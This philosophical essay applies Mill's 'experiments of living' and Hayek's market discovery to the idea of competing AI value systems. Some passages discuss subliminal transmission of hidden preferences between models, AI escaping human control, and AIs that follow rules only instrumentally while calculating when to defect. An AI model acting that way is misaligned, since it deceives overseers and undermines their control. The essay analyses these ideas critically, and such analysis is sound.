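# Experiments in Living, Competition as Discovery, and the Values of AI Systems

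## The argument and its premises

The experimental case for liberty is a family of arguments in political philosophy and economics. They all start from the premise that nobody knows the best way to live, or the best use of a society's resources, and conclude that people should be free to try different things and keep what turns out well. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, applied this reasoning to ways of life. In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek applied it to markets, and the philosopher Karl Popper to governments and their policies. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, counts Mill and Hayek as defining figures for liberal freedom of choice because both ground it in claims about knowledge.

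Several writers now extend the reasoning to AI. They argue that if free societies reveal better ways of living, free competition among AI systems with different values should reveal better values. Critics answer that such competition would reward whatever values spread, whether good or bad.

Versions of the extension differ in strength. The Cosmos Institute's *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar*, a discussion guide that applies Mill and Hayek to AI, takes from Hayek the idea that diversity works as a discovery mechanism, with thousands of experiments running in parallel. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that markets and democracy should govern even a far future full of AI agents, because liberal mechanisms "systematically discover better futures". The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* on the blog Overcoming Bias, hopes that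 capitalism will evolve "more adaptive AI cultures". The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests in the keynote *When does competition lead to recognisable values* (2025) that competition among trillions of AIs might produce values humans would recognise, since competition produced human values.

Written out in steps, the general argument needs six premises:

1. We do not know what is best.
2. Different people or groups try different things.
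3. Someone can see the results.
4. Someone judges the results by a standard that matters.
5. What the judge finds better spreads, and people can drop what the judge finds worse.
6. Failures stay contained, so that a bad experiment does not ruin those who never joined it or end the experimenting.

The conclusion is that things will tend to improve in the long run, even if many experiments fail.

Ignorance is the reason for allowing variety at all: if somebody already knew the best way to live, trying the others would be waste. But ignorance and variety alone yield only a lot of different lives. The improvement comes from premises 3 to 5, and those rely on an evaluator, meaning whoever judges the result of an experiment and can affect whether others continue, copy or drop it. (An evaluator has several separate tasks, and different parties may perform them.)

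A toy calculation shows how the benefit of variety depends on the evaluator's standard. Suppose an evaluator scores *n* variants on some standard and keeps the one with the highest score. If true worth and score are jointly normal with correlation *r*, the winner's expected worth, in standard deviations above the average variant, is *r* times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 1.5 for ten draws and 2.5 for a hundred. With *r* at 0.5, going from ten variants to a hundred raises the expected gain from roughly 0.8 to 1.25. With *r* at zero, the winner among a hundred is expected to be no better than a variant picked at random. With *r* at −0.2, the winner's expected worth is about 0.3 below average among ten variants and 0.5 below among a hundred. Since more variety increases both the benefit of a good standard and the harm of a bad one,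 advice to encourage variety is incomplete unless it specifies who selects among the variants and by what standard.

### What an AI lineage is

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. A value system is the stable pattern of what a person, culture or AI system pursues, avoids and treats as a reason. A model's value system depends on its weights and on the instructions it receives when it runs. Because its weights are a file, an AI system can pass on its traits in ways that people cannot.

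An AI lineage is a series of AI systems in which later systems inherit traits from earlier ones. This happens when someone copies a model's weights, fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), or uses distillation, which means training a new "student" model to imitate the output of an older "teacher" model.

Some writers define lineage much more broadly. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that developers who train a model from scratch still reuse architectures, datasets and training environments, and counts that as inheritance too. Hanson's notion of a descendant, in Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, even covers a novel that leads another author to write a similar one. Under a definition that broad, nearly everything belongs to some lineage, so it is hard to ask whether a particular value has passed from one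 system to the next. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, treats learning within a single training run as development, and reserves the term "evolution" for what happens across whole trained models as developers copy, modify, distil or abandon them.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One tree begins with IBM's language model granite-3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite has eighteen direct children. Five are fine-tunes, and thirteen are quantised versions, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

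Across the whole repository, Laufer and colleagues found that models from one family resemble each other more than random pairs do. They also found that two fine-tunes of the same parent are, on average, more like each other than either is like the parent, which ordinary inheritance with random mutation would not produce. This is probably because developers change things on purpose, and many of them want the same changes. The licence differs between parent and child in about 15% of cases and the stated task in 23%, and the changes are overwhelmingly in one direction. Models that supported many languages have descendants that list only English. Documentation shrinks by about half from parent to child.

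This matters for premise 2. A million variants whose makers all push the same way explore much less than the number suggests.

However, the study's bearing on the argument is limited because it tracks traits taken from metadata and documentation, such as licence, language and task, not values. A fine-tuned model could keep all of its parent's labels and still behave quite differently. The trees also depend on developers declaring a model's parent, and many don't. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reported that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry.

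AI lineages also mix, because developers merge models and borrow one another's improvements across families. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that such borrowing tangles the lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction" as an explanation. Improvements a model acquires through learning can also pass directly to its successors, which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characteristics. Variation in AI is therefore faster and much more deliberate than in biology.

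A copied model trivially keeps its parent's values. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's values and may keep or overwrite them. Distillation is the interesting case because it transfers no weights. It can certainly pass on working habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a coding model with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the student had acquired the teacher's full vocabulary of actions, though it used them less evenly. Closer copying was barely associated with success, as the student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures and its failed runs shared 19.3%.

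Preferences can also pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning. Experimenters instruct a teacher model to love pandas, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter the lists and fine-tune a student model on what remains, which contains nothing about pandas. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it quite often answers "panda". Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* and tested it with politicians. In one case, a student gave Donald Trump as its answer about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But the effect was inconsistent. In the same model it was reversed for elephants, dogs and tigers, and a model from another family showed almost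 no effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu used paraphrased sentences instead of numbers and raised a student's preference for an animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of that animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA saves compute in fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. In their experiments the effect appeared only with add-ons of medium size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model chose the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) matched the one from training. Without the prompt it did so in 13%, compared with 9% before training. The replication by van der Weijden and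 colleagues does not resolve this objection, since they also trained their students with LoRA.

Hidden transmission of preferences occurs in some laboratory set-ups, but that doesn't justify assuming it occurs in general. Where it does occur, it is a problem for premise 5, because an evaluator who picks a teacher model for its good code may also be spreading preferences that no one has examined.

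### Who is experimenting?

People often run together two quite different versions of the extension to AI.

In one kind of experiment, people try out AI systems with different values. A hospital, for example, might try several AI assistants, one more cautious and another more blunt, and keep the one that serves patients and staff best. People judge the assistants' values by human standards and by their effects on human lives.

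In the other, the AI systems are the experimenters. Each lineage uses its own resources to pursue what it values, and the outcome is the result of the experiment. Millidge describes such a world, with trillions of competing AIs. Here it is no longer obvious who the judge in premise 4 is. The AI systems might be the judges, each assessing its own way of life or its neighbours', or there might be no judge, with some lineages simply leaving more copies than others.

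In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a related distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich speak of domesticated AI and of AI "going feral". These terms concern control over copying, which is separate from whose standard is used to judge results. A company could strictly control which models it copies and still let the models decide among themselves which of their projects had gone well. An ecosystem may contain no evaluator at all, in which case premise 4 is missing.

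The two camps disagree about how secure human control is. Boudry and Friederich expect foresighted designers to select for docility, as farmers did with cattle, and deny that a ruthless market amounts to blind selection. Müller and colleagues disagree. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of their work, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which helps a system escape control. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI can test only its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures easy to miss. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the breeder and ecosystem distinction useful but complain that regulators have no measurable threshold for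 when a system is evolvable enough to need controls. More important here, both camps regard uncontrolled evolution of AI as a grave danger, and neither offers it as a way to find better values.

Evidence about human experimenters is easily misapplied to AI ones. Goldstein and Salib defend markets partly because markets draw out tacit knowledge, the kind that workers and consumers have but cannot put into words. That is a good reason to let people choose among AI products. But in the far future they describe, AIs also participate in the economy and perhaps vote. When the customer is an AI system, its purchases reveal what that system wants. The success of markets among humans doesn't settle whether anyone should be pleased to see those wants satisfied.

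### Means and ends

Experiments are very good at showing which means better serves a fixed end. Two hospitals that both want fewer infections, for example, can adopt different hand-washing rules and compare the counts. But a community organised around devotion and one organised around adventure may each flourish by its own standards, and they have no shared count to compare because they disagree about what is worth counting.

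Much of the evidence for competition concerns means rather than ends. Goldstein and Salib set aside which values should prevail and ask which institutions are likely to steer towards better outcomes. They also acknowledge that the standard theorems on market efficiency are based on preference satisfaction, and that someone who thinks pleasure is what counts would want a different measure. A market can be very good at finding ways to give buyers what they want without settling whether they want the right things.

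Millidge tries to explain how cooperation goes from being a means to being an end. He argues that competition favours cooperation because those who cooperate beat those who fight alone. Working out when betrayal would be advantageous takes too much computation for creatures with limited brains, so they settle on blanket rules against stealing and killing, and over generations these rules become values such as honour and kindness. One commenter on the keynote objected that this conflates cooperating for advantage with real friendship, which continues even when cooperation is no longer advantageous. Another wrote that neither competition nor its absence systematically produces goodness. Millidge largely agreed, but replied that competition can produce goodness, depending on the circumstances, and did so in human evolution.

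One of those circumstances looks doubtful for AI. Millidge argues that the rules become values because calculation takes a lot of effort, but according to the keynote, AIs may be clever enough to keep calculating the best moment to defect indefinitely. They would then have learned that following the rules is a very effective way to achieve their existing goals, without coming to value the rules themselves.

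People sometimes learn which ends are worth pursuing. Someone might get the career they had wanted for ten years and find it empty. They can discover this because they care about other things too and can judge the career against them. An AI system whose only end was making paperclips, and which judged its life by the number of paperclips, could discover better machinery but not that paperclips were a poor thing to live for. Competition among such systems could reveal better ends only if some evaluator had a standard broader than the end being tested.

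## Mill's experiments of living

Mill defends free speech in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). In the third, where the phrase "experiments of living" appears, he argues that the same reasons support the freedom to act on one's opinions, within limits. His argument has five steps, though he doesn't number them: people are fallible, they differ in character, they try out ways of life at their own risk, others see the results, and others are free to follow their example.

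Mill argues from fallibility mainly in the chapter on speech. People who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty, yet people in every age have held opinions that later generations found absurd. An obvious objection is that governments already act on fallible judgement when they levy taxes or go to war, so they may also do so when they suppress opinions. Mill answers that we can rely on an opinion when everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has. Forbidding refutation removes that reason for relying on it. By the same reasoning, we have more reason to trust a custom if people kept to it when they were free to live differently.

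Mill gives custom some weight. He thinks it absurd to live as though nobody had ever learned anything, and he treats traditions as evidence of what experience taught other people. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Even if they interpreted it correctly, their conclusions may not suit someone whose character and circumstances are very different from theirs.

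Mill thought society needed variety and was losing it. In his view, the English of the 1850s increasingly read the same things, went to the same places and hoped for the same things, and he blamed education, commerce, better communications and above all public opinion. He credited Europe's progress to the differences between its nations and classes. He used China as a warning. Its sages had given it excellent customs, which it taught to everyone, and he believed it had then stood still for thousands of years. The history is crude, but Mill's underlying idea was that meeting someone unlike you draws your attention to what your own way of life lacks, or to what you might gain by combining theirs with yours.

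The trial has to be at the experimenter's own risk. Mill would let a newspaper print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but would not let a speaker shout it at an angry crowd outside a corn-dealer's house. He knows that almost anything a person does may affect others in the end, so he protects only conduct that directly affects oneself, or that affects others with their free and undeceived consent. The limit protects bystanders and keeps failures contained. (It is a good deal harder to apply to an AI system that millions of people use.)

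*When Experiments in Living Go Awry* (Swan, 2007) stresses how harshly Mill allows onlookers to respond to an experiment in living. They may find a person's way of life contemptible, avoid his company, warn their friends about him and try to talk him out of it. But they must not punish him, whether by law or by organised social pressure. Hayek thought Mill overstated the case for liberty by counting public disapproval as coercion. Swan sides with Mill because social pressure can stunt a person's individuality, just as a law can. The line between warning friends and organising a boycott is hard to draw, though, and Swan doesn't claim otherwise.

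Finally, people copy what they admire. Mill wants the widest scope for unusual conduct so that people can see, in time, which parts of it deserve to become customs. He thinks only a few people, compared with the whole of mankind, make experiments that would improve on established practice if others adopted them. He calls these few "the salt of the earth", but says all they can claim is "freedom to point out the way". He refuses them any power to compel others, since compulsion would stop everyone else developing and would corrupt the gifted person too.

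Because good experiments are so rare, a great deal depends on who picks them out. Mill leaves this to ordinary members of the public, whom he calls "collective mediocrity" in the same chapter, so he needs them to recognise improvements they could not have thought of. He argues that unoriginal people cannot see beforehand what originality will do for them, but that the average person can respond to wise and noble things once shown them. A practical trial can therefore show people the value of an improvement in a way that a pamphlet can't.

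### Who is fit to judge

Mill excludes children from this liberty, along with people in what he calls "backward states of society". He thinks despotism is a legitimate way to govern such societies if it aims at improvement and achieves it. In his view, the principle of liberty applies only once people have become capable of improving through free and equal discussion. Until then, he writes, they can only obey a ruler like Akbar or Charlemagne, if they are lucky enough to find one.

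Mill's exclusion of peoples who cannot yet learn from argument is consistent with his account of how people correct their mistakes. He thought they do so through discussion and experience, and that experience alone is not enough because very few facts are clear without interpretation. People who could not learn from argument would see the results of an experiment without being able to tell what they meant. But somebody has to decide which peoples have reached that stage, and a ruler who gains from the exclusion is a poor judge of whether it is justified. Mill had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, and he drew the line in a way that suited an empire.

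In *Utilitarianism* (1861) Mill defines a competent judge more exactly, as someone who has experienced both of the pleasures being compared. The more desirable pleasure is the one that all or almost all such judges decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is higher in quality. Where the judges disagree, Mill treats the majority's verdict as final. He discounts a fool's disagreement with Socrates about whose life is better because the fool knows only one side of the question.

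This test is workable for wine, and perhaps for comparing poetry with parlour games, but it is much harder to apply to whole lives. Nobody can spend forty years as a monk and the same forty years raising six children, and someone who tries each for a while hasn't experienced either in the form that matters to the people who live that way. The onlookers in *On Liberty*, who decide what to copy, mostly know only one side. So Mill relies on two kinds of judge: people who have lived both ways and can compare them, and a public that hasn't but whose imitation determines what spreads. If the public doesn't listen to the experienced judges, their good judgement has no effect.

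### Choosing as part of living well

The arguments so far treat liberty as a means of discovery. Mill also argues that choosing for oneself is part of what makes a life go well, and he moves between the two arguments so freely that the difference is easy to miss. People exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and these faculties, like muscles, weaken without use. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Even if others steered him into an otherwise good life, he would still miss the good of choosing it himself.

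Mill then imagines machines, "automatons in human form", that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the men and women of his own day with them, though he considered those people starved specimens of what human nature could produce. His objection concerns what sort of beings do these things, not how much gets done, since the automatons do the same work. Nor does it depend on a loss of discoveries, because it would still hold if people had already found every useful custom and the automatons followed them all.

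If a perfectly reliable book listed the best life for each person, the discovery argument would give no reason for liberty, but the argument from choice would still count against making people follow the book. If choosing had no value of its own, discovery would still justify experiments, but they would not have to be voluntary. A government could assign citizens to different ways of life at random and compare them ten years later, which would be better science than relying on volunteers. The discovery argument alone can't explain why Mill would have hated this.

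Philosophers have long disputed whether a utilitarian is entitled to value choice in this way. Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, defends Mill by counting actions that concern only the agent as outcomes, along with their later effects. A freely chosen life can then be a better outcome than an otherwise identical life that someone else imposed.

Mill also argues that different ways of living suit different people. He says a man can't get a coat or a pair of boots to fit him unless they are made to measure or he has a warehouse to choose from, and he doubts that lives are easier to fit. The same way of living can keep one person's faculties in good order and crush another's. If Mill is right, many experiments show only what suits the experimenter. Others can learn from them that the option exists, but they have to try it to find out whether it suits them.

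Writers who extend Mill's ideas to AI mostly use the discovery argument. The argument from choice would apply to AI systems only if their lives could go better or worse for them.

### Whose experiment is it?

Mill had been the subject of an experiment. His father, James Mill, educated him from early childhood on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, who held that pleasures differ only in amount, not in kind. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about. He realised that he would not, and sank into a depression that lasted for months. He found no remedy in Bentham's theory, but poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him.

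Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats this episode as the model of an experiment in living, in which a person tests from within the conception of the good she has been living by. To pass, the conception must give her a way of understanding herself that she finds compelling and that can explain both her crisis and her recovery. Bentham's view failed this test for Mill, while a view that distinguished higher pleasures from lower ones did better. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, observes that this makes the experiment strikingly first-personal and partly a kind of therapy.

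One young man's depression is weak evidence about the nature of the good. Many people break down at twenty without having been raised on Bentham, and Mill might have recovered without Wordsworth. But Mill was a follower who knew Bentham's theory about as well as anyone alive, and it could not explain what had happened to him. That counts against a theory of what is good for people, though a critic could fairly ask how many other followers were doing fine.

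Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, extends Mill's experiments from individual lives to whole societies. He thinks a political culture is justified by people's ability to reject the consensus and try something else, rather than by reasons all citizens share. Groups test ideas of the right (what people owe each other) as well as ideas of the good, and the testing never finishes. It can reveal improvements and also show why some existing arrangements work so well. Muldoon reads Mill as holding that our justification is stronger when fewer people share the same conception of the good, which makes sense if agreement means little among people who have never encountered an alternative.

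Muldoon's version can address questions that no single life could settle, such as how different religions can share a town, but its results are less definite. Mill knew when Bentham's theory had failed him, but in a continuous experiment with a whole population, some groups will say that an arrangement has failed while others say it is flourishing, and there is no point at which anyone assesses the overall result.

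New Lanark, a mill village in Scotland, is a hard case for both accounts. Robert Owen, a self-made cotton manufacturer who later became a famous socialist, ran the village in the early nineteenth century and, in *A New View of Society*, described it as an experiment. He housed his workers well, put off child labour so that children could go to school first, and left time in the working week for public lectures. Schliesser reports that, by all accounts, the village made Owen a great deal of money. Owen had a rough comparison in what he called a "very partial" earlier attempt by his father-in-law, who had left much of the supervision to others. Owen concluded that his principles applied to all times, persons and circumstances, but he published no protocols or data.

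Schliesser points out that New Lanark has the features Muldoon asks for, since it was collective, lasted for years and put principles into practice. But the workers chose neither the principles nor the measure of success. Owen judged the village by whether its people became orderly, productive, generous and less inclined to crime. Teachers drilled his principles into the children from a very early age, so Owen could have learned little from any approval of the village they expressed as adults.

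Still, Mill's education was no more voluntary than the experiment at New Lanark. The two cases differ in who judged the results. Mill, the subject, eventually judged against the experimenters and changed how he lived, whereas the judgment of New Lanark that reached the public was Owen's. A worker could presumably leave, but would have lost both job and house. Owen then proposed to apply his principles to the whole nation from the top down. Mill's rule that one may only point out the way forbids this, and Schliesser suggests reading *On Liberty* partly as an attack on the spirit of such proposals. Later in life Owen turned to organising small communities from the bottom up, most famously New Harmony in Indiana.

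Writers on AI ethics have borrowed Mill's phrase and raise a similar worry about who decides. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that each definition of artificial general intelligence they examine builds in a view of what is valuable. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it by performance at most economically valuable work, which treats other kinds of work as mattering less. Citing Mill and Anderson, they suggest that people who state such assumptions openly will make more intelligent "experiments in living". They also argue that when large corporations alone promote a vision of AI that will change everyone's life, power rather than legitimacy decides whose values prevail. In these experiments, people do the testing and judging, and AI is one of the things they try.

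### The ending of slavery in the British colonies

In May 1833 Edward Stanley, the British colonial secretary, introduced the resolution for emancipation in Parliament and called it a "mighty experiment". According to Readex, a publisher of historical archives, 800,000 enslaved people gained their freedom on 1 August 1834, most of them in the Caribbean. For most, this freedom was nominal, because the government required a period of "apprenticeship" in which they went on working for their former owners. King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* explains that ministers hoped this would ease the transition and keep the sugar estates supplied with labour. Antigua freed everyone at once, without apprenticeship, and did well. In Jamaica, where about half the enslaved people under British rule lived, hardly anyone liked the scheme, because the workers wanted complete freedom and the planters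 resented losing absolute power. Apprenticeship ended in 1838.

In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, Elizabeth Anderson, who had written about Mill's breakdown two decades earlier, considered what the experiment was supposed to find out. Fuerstein summarises her answer in *Democratic Experiments*. Before emancipation, many people assumed that without coercion the freed workers would do only enough to feed themselves, and that economic progress would stop. This fear rested largely on a belief that black people were naturally lazy and cared for nothing beyond subsistence. Emancipation showed that wages and other incentives could get enough work done, and that an industrialising economy depended much less on the kind of field labour that slaves had provided. When the prediction failed, the view of human nature behind it lost its support, and people gradually came to see free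 labour as right in itself, regardless of its effect on output.

This is a good example of an experiment in means correcting a judgement about ends. Slavery's defenders supported their moral conclusion with a factual belief about what black people were like, and that belief could be tested.

But people disagreed about what the results showed. Jamaica's economy collapsed after 1838, and American supporters of slavery cited it as proof that abolition brings ruin. The American journalist John Bigelow visited the island, and in *Jamaica in 1850* he blamed incompetent absentee planters and an obsolete colonial system. He also reported that many former slaves had become successful small landowners. The two sides were partly describing the same events. When a man left the cane fields to farm his own plot, he got what he wanted from freedom, but a planter lost a worker and the island exported less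 sugar.

Even supporters of emancipation tended to judge it by the planters' standard. Booth (2023), in *A New System of Restraint*, finds that abolitionists, British officials and free Jamaicans, all frightened by what they had heard of the Haitian Revolution, agreed that abolition should be orderly and that the freed people should keep growing export crops. Emancipation in Jamaica was at best a disappointment by that standard, but it was a large success by the standard of the people who had been slaves, though they still had a great deal to fight for.

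Anderson thinks the freed people's verdict deserves special weight because power biases moral judgment. In Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that when powerful people can impose moral rules on others who have little choice, the rules will favour the powerful, who will sincerely think them fair. One of her examples is the French philosopher Condorcet, an abolitionist who wanted women to have equal rights immediately because he thought anything else violated their rights. He admitted that slavery also violated the rights of slaves, yet he proposed to free them over decades.

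American slaveholders went further and wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. Anderson answers that enslaved people kept escaping north, while free workers did not move south in any numbers to become slaves. Those who escaped had lived as slaves and knew something of what freedom offered, and they risked their lives for it. This is about as close as historical evidence gets to Mill's test by experienced judges, and it doesn't depend on comparing sugar exports.

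Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, adds that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States helped to shape the experiment as well as judge it, by fighting over the terms of free labour. Their participation led to greater freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted based on their own moral arguments. She concludes more generally that experiments in living correct moral bias more reliably when everyone affected can help to construct and interpret them.

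There is a danger of circularity here, because we approve of the judges who approved of abolition on the grounds that we approve of it ourselves. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid this by evaluating how a change came about. If people changed their norms through learning, by reducing bias or trying alternatives, that gives us some reason to count the result as progress before we ask whether we like it. But Fuerstein, who shares much of her approach, has since suggested in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* that the idea of progress may itself depend on certain liberal commitments.

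The doubt seems correct but limited. Anderson's bias test assumes that a slave's judgement of slavery counts, which the planters denied. The results of emancipation could refute their factual claims about idleness, but no amount of such evidence could have shown that the freed people were entitled to a say in what the results meant. That premise had to come from moral argument, or from the freed people's refusal to accept anything else.

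### Bad variety and altered tastes

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer and one of Mill's fiercest Victorian critics, objected in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) that variety is not good in itself. A nation in which everyone is sober is less varied than one in which half the people are habitual drunkards, but Stephen thought the sober nation was plainly better. Mill had left himself open to this objection by writing that it is good for there to be differences, "even though not for the better", and that in his age the mere refusal to bend to custom was a service.

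Mill's remark about eccentricity, however, was about his own time. He thought nonconformity was valuable in the 1850s because public opinion had made it so hard, and he says that in other times there was no advantage in acting differently unless one also acted better. Much of the rest of his argument doesn't depend on variety being good in itself either. He argues that people need contrasts to notice their own faults, and that different people need different lives. Drunkenness does little to meet either need. Sober people already know a good deal about it, and they are free to say what they know and to avoid drunkards.

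So Stephen is right about variety as such, but this barely weakens the discovery argument. Mill does still need someone to discard the failures. Swan similarly argues that if it is bad for tradition to go unquestioned, it is bad for novelties to go unquestioned too. Mill compares human nature to a tree that must grow on all sides, and Swan notes that gardeners also prune trees.

A harder objection is that a way of living may change the taste of the person judging it. Suppose a man takes up opium and a year later says he prefers his new life to the old one. He has experienced both, so he seems to qualify as a judge under the test in *Utilitarianism*. But the drug may have produced the preference without making his life better. The same doubt applies to the children of New Lanark, and to Mill himself, whose love of poetry came partly from reading it.

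Mill saw part of the problem, which is that some people who have known the higher pleasures sink into the lower ones. He replied that the capacity for higher pleasures is easily lost through neglect, and that these people have lost it. This may well be true of many of them, but it is too convenient as a general rule, because it lets us disqualify any experienced judge who prefers the lower pleasures. An opium-eater could say just as confidently that sober people have lost their capacity for bliss.

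Fuerstein's better reply is that an experiment is sometimes meant to change the person judging it. He builds on the American philosopher John Dewey, who treated value judgements as hypotheses. In Dewey's view, when we call something valuable, we predict that pursuing it will relieve a dissatisfaction with how we live now, even when we fully understand what it involves, what it takes to get it, and how it affects other things we care about. Feelings are part of the evidence because people notice what matters through them. People's feelings about others depend on the relationships their institutions allow. For example, someone who has met black people only as servants has had little chance to learn what they care about.

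That would explain a pattern Fuerstein finds in several cases of moral progress, where the change came before broad agreement. American courts ordered schools to desegregate in 1954 against massive opposition, which faded only over many years. Same-sex marriage began to gain broad support in the United States only after a series of victories in courts and legislatures. Argument alone had failed to persuade much of the public. Living under the new rules changed how people felt, and Fuerstein counts that change as insight.

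But people also get used to bad things, and from the outside this looks much like learning. A change of feeling is more likely to be learning when it comes with the correction of a false belief, as happened with the supposed idleness of freed workers. It is also more likely to be learning if people can still say what used to attract them to the old arrangement and what they had overlooked, which the opium-eater may find difficult. Fuerstein adds that a judgement is more trustworthy when diverse people keep confirming it over time, inquiry is open, and the dissatisfied have enough political power to reopen the question.

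These checks all depend on someone who remembers the alternative or still lives it. If Owen had trained the whole nation on the principles of New Lanark, as he wished, nobody would have been left a generation later to make the comparison.

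## Hayek's market competition as a discovery procedure

Mill relied on people to adopt a good experiment after watching it and liking what they saw, but markets spread things differently. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a lecture he gave in German at Kiel in 1968, Hayek (2002) starts from the observation that a contest, such as a race, an examination or a poetry prize, is worth holding only when nobody knows beforehand who will win. He thinks the same of markets. If an official knew what everyone wanted and who could make it most cheaply, the official could give the orders, and competition would be a wasteful way to get the same result.

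Hayek complains that economics textbooks assume away the need for discovery. Their model of "perfect competition" describes a state in which buyers and sellers already know everything relevant, so competition must already have finished.

Traders competing in a market discover who wants what and who can supply it, facts that may be out of date by next month, whereas scientists look for general facts that stay true long enough to prove their worth. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so the shipper couldn't simply report it to a ministry. Statistics would also leave it out, because they lump together goods that differ in location and quality.

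### Two sellers and the price of tin

In the 1945 essay, Hayek imagines that tin has become scarcer somewhere in the world. Tin users see a higher price and use less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Suppose Ada and Ben both make lanterns and sell them for £10. Ada uses a kilo of tin per lantern and £4 of everything else. Ben works more slowly and wastes less, so he uses half a kilo of tin and £7 of everything else. With tin at £4 a kilo, Ada has the better method, because her lantern costs £8 to make and Ben's costs £9.

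Then tin goes up to £8. Ada's lantern now costs £12 to make and Ben's £11. Both lose money at the old price, so both make fewer lanterns, and the price rises to, say, £11.50. Some customers switch to candles. Ben earns 50p on each lantern and Ada loses 50p. She can copy Ben's method, look for a third method or leave the trade. If she copies him or leaves, she frees some tin for others who are willing to pay £8 for it.

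Before all this, nobody knew which customers would still want a lantern at £11.50. Ben had no idea that his method would become the cheaper one once tin passed £6 a kilo. It will lose that advantage if tin falls back below £6.

Discovery through competition depends on Ada's loss as much as on Ben's profit. Hayek writes in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, his three-volume work of the 1970s, that one of the chief tasks of competition is to show which plans are false. He accepts that losses are often bad luck. Ada did nothing wrong, but if someone made up her losses every month, she would have no reason to stop using a kilo of tin.

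The evaluators here are the lantern buyers and the rival users of tin. Each of them judges only whether a thing is worth its price to them. Nobody has to compare entire ways of life, which is a great strength of Hayek's version of the argument. However, the price of tin carries no information about why anyone wants it. Whoever outbid Ada may have been equipping a hospital or building slot machines. Hayek acknowledges that people in a market sometimes help to achieve ends they would disapprove of if they knew about them. He regards this as a strength, because it lets people with different ends cooperate without first agreeing on which ends are best.

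### The verification problem

Hayek admits that the theory of competition can never be verified in the cases where it is interesting, because if nobody knows the facts beforehand, nobody can tell afterwards how many of them competition missed. One could test the theory in an artificial market where the observer knows all the facts, but he thinks the result would be of little interest and the test probably not worth running.

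The American economist Vernon Smith was already running such tests. *Discovery processes, science, and 'knowledge–how'* (Smith, 2015) traces this work to auctions Smith held in the 1960s. The experimenter privately assigns each buyer a value for the good and each seller a cost, then lets them call out bids and offers. Traders know only their own figures, but the experimenter knows them all and can work out which trades would capture all the possible gains. Smith found that the traders could reach that outcome without anyone aiming at it, and was astounded that Hayek had described the experiment so clearly and seen no use for it.

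Irwin and Yuengert (2016) defend Hayek in *The Laboratory as a Discovery Process?*, pointing out that Smith changed Hayek's claim to test it. Hayek was talking about facts that no single mind can know, but in Smith's experiment the experimenter knows all the relevant facts and no trader needs to know them. The experimenter also fixes what the participants want by paying them for it. Hayek thought people's aims change as they compete, which makes it unclear whether to judge the outcome by their initial or final aims.

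Hayek was probably too dismissive. It is useful to test a method on cases where the answer is known before relying on it where the answer is unknown, and Smith's auctions are a test of that kind. But the point about fixed aims still holds, and it matters more to anyone interested in values. The auctions show that trading can find good ways to satisfy wants that the experimenter has set. An experiment of the same design couldn't show that trading helps people find out what is worth wanting, because the experimenter would already need to know the answer to score the results.

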